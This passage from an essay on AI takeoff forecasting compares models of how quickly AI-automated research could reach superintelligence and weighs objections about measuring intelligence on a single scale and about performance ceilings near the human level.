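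This method has the advantage that people can measure the first part before they have to trust the forecast. But they can measure it only when AI is close to automating research. Greenblatt also warns that they have to correct for any help AI was giving by then. If AI had already tripled the speed of research, people without AI would have needed about three times as long for the same crossing.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner

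The forecasts behind "AI 2027" started instead from a guess about how long people would need to do the work without AI. The median was 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best researchers to a superintelligent AI researcher. Over that stretch, AI would speed up research by a factor that rose from 25 to 250. If the factor rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of that work, the 19 years of work would take less than four months.

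AI Futures Project estimated that the next step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years. With research sped up by a factor that rises from 250 to 2,000 during the step, the same calculation gives about two months. But the 80% range for the 95-year estimate ran from 2.4 years to a million. At those speeds, 2.4 years of work would take a day and a half, and a million years would take about 1,700 years. The scenario's famous dates came from the middle of this range, which included almost every view anyone has held about takeoff.

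Tom Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, modeled AI that improves its own software on a fixed supply of computers. According to the AI Futures Project, whether progress accelerates depends mainly on how quickly AI has become more efficient at reaching the same performance, compared with the research this took. The key quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Davidson and Houlden treat all improvements in AI as extra workers, so their scale has a true zero, but someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

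The AI Futures Project objects to that unit and thinks an explosion would come mostly from better research taste. In its own model, with the median settings, taste doesn't improve quite fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. From taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in "AI 2027" each took about 30% less time.

In Yudkowsky's old series from the Extropians list, progress ran away only if d, the factor by which each doubling got harder, was below 2. "AI 2027" corresponds to a d of about 1.4, and the newer model to about 2.4. If the first doubling takes six months, a d of 1.4 leads to infinite speed after 20 months. With a d of 2.4, ten doublings take 13 years.

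The group is far from sure whether doublings speed up, but they do in 38% of its simulations. Computing power also keeps growing in the model, which makes takeoff faster than these figures suggest. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

The change from the old model to the new one came mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group based this estimate on how long AI has taken to cross the human range on various measures. Records like those Grace began collecting in 2015 have thus become an input to a takeoff forecast. If these records mostly cover tasks with quick feedback, AI could take longer to cross the human range in research taste.

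### One number for a strange intelligence

All these forecasts depend on placing a machine on a line that runs through the human range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no such line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. If one formula gives a machine a general intelligence score of 3.56, another equally plausible formula will give it a very different score.

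Even when the measurements are correct, the choice of formula can determine whether a machine ranks above or below people. Suppose an ordinary person scores 100 at both mathematics and practical planning, and a machine scores 400 and 40. The machine's average is 220, more than twice the person's and well above the human range. If we multiply the two scores and take the square root, which penalizes weakness more, the machine gets 126, just above the ordinary person. If a machine is only as good as its worst ability, it gets 40, far below the ordinary person.

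*A Definition of AGI* (2025) is open to this objection because it combines many abilities into one score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a profile like that of Burnell and colleagues. They still have to choose the ten faculties and the tests, but they don't have to decide how much being good at mathematics makes up for being bad at planning.

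Greenblatt replies that a machine doesn't need to be better than people at everything. He expects AI to be radically superhuman at some parts of a job by the time it can compete with the best experts at the whole job, and thinks it could often use its strengths to get around its weaknesses. The AI Futures Project likewise bases the early part of its takeoff forecast on AI research alone, and calls its translation from research skill to general ability very rough.

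This is a good defense of forecasts about an intelligence explosion, which needs machines to be better at only one thing. We can measure that ability by its results, such as how much faster AI improves, without a theory of general intelligence. The defense doesn't justify a milestone that requires a machine to be two gaps above the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our minds are built differently from machines. If they are right, an intelligence explosion could be well under way while machines still fell short of that milestone.

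### When the best people are near the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They accept that machines can far surpass people at chess, but think few real tasks leave so much room for improvement. They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks, such as forecasting elections and other political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because the remaining failures are due to chance.

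The Brier score, where lower is better, illustrates such a ceiling. Suppose an election is truly uncertain, and one candidate has an 80% chance of winning. Someone who guesses 50% will score 0.50 on average, a good forecaster who says 70% will score 0.34, and a perfect forecaster who says 80% will score 0.32. The good forecaster has made nearly all the possible improvement over guessing. A machine, however many standard deviations better, could lower the average score by only another 0.02.

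We can't tell in advance which events are like this. Before Tetlock's superforecasters did much better, ordinary forecasters might also have thought that there was little left to gain. But the example shows a weakness in every forecast that extends human differences upward. We can't infer how much room there is above the best person from the gap between the best and the median.

Greenblatt accepts that returns could fall steeply just beyond the human range, even in fields where they don't within it. He expects AI research to be less prone to this than most fields, since the best researchers seem to be far more productive than the median ones. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that AI will stop near the human level, but mostly because machines can be copied, run faster and share what they learn.

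A limit on how well anyone could choose experiments would matter for an intelligence explosion, though a limit on election forecasting hardly does. Our best human researcher produces eight times as much as the median. If the best possible researcher could produce only ten times as much as the median, a machine could improve on our best human by at most a quarter, and both columns of the example would be wrong in every row above the best human. Even so, on the day it automated research, Greenblatt's company would have the equivalent of a million top researchers, even if none were smarter than the best person, but they would all have to share the same computers for their experiments.
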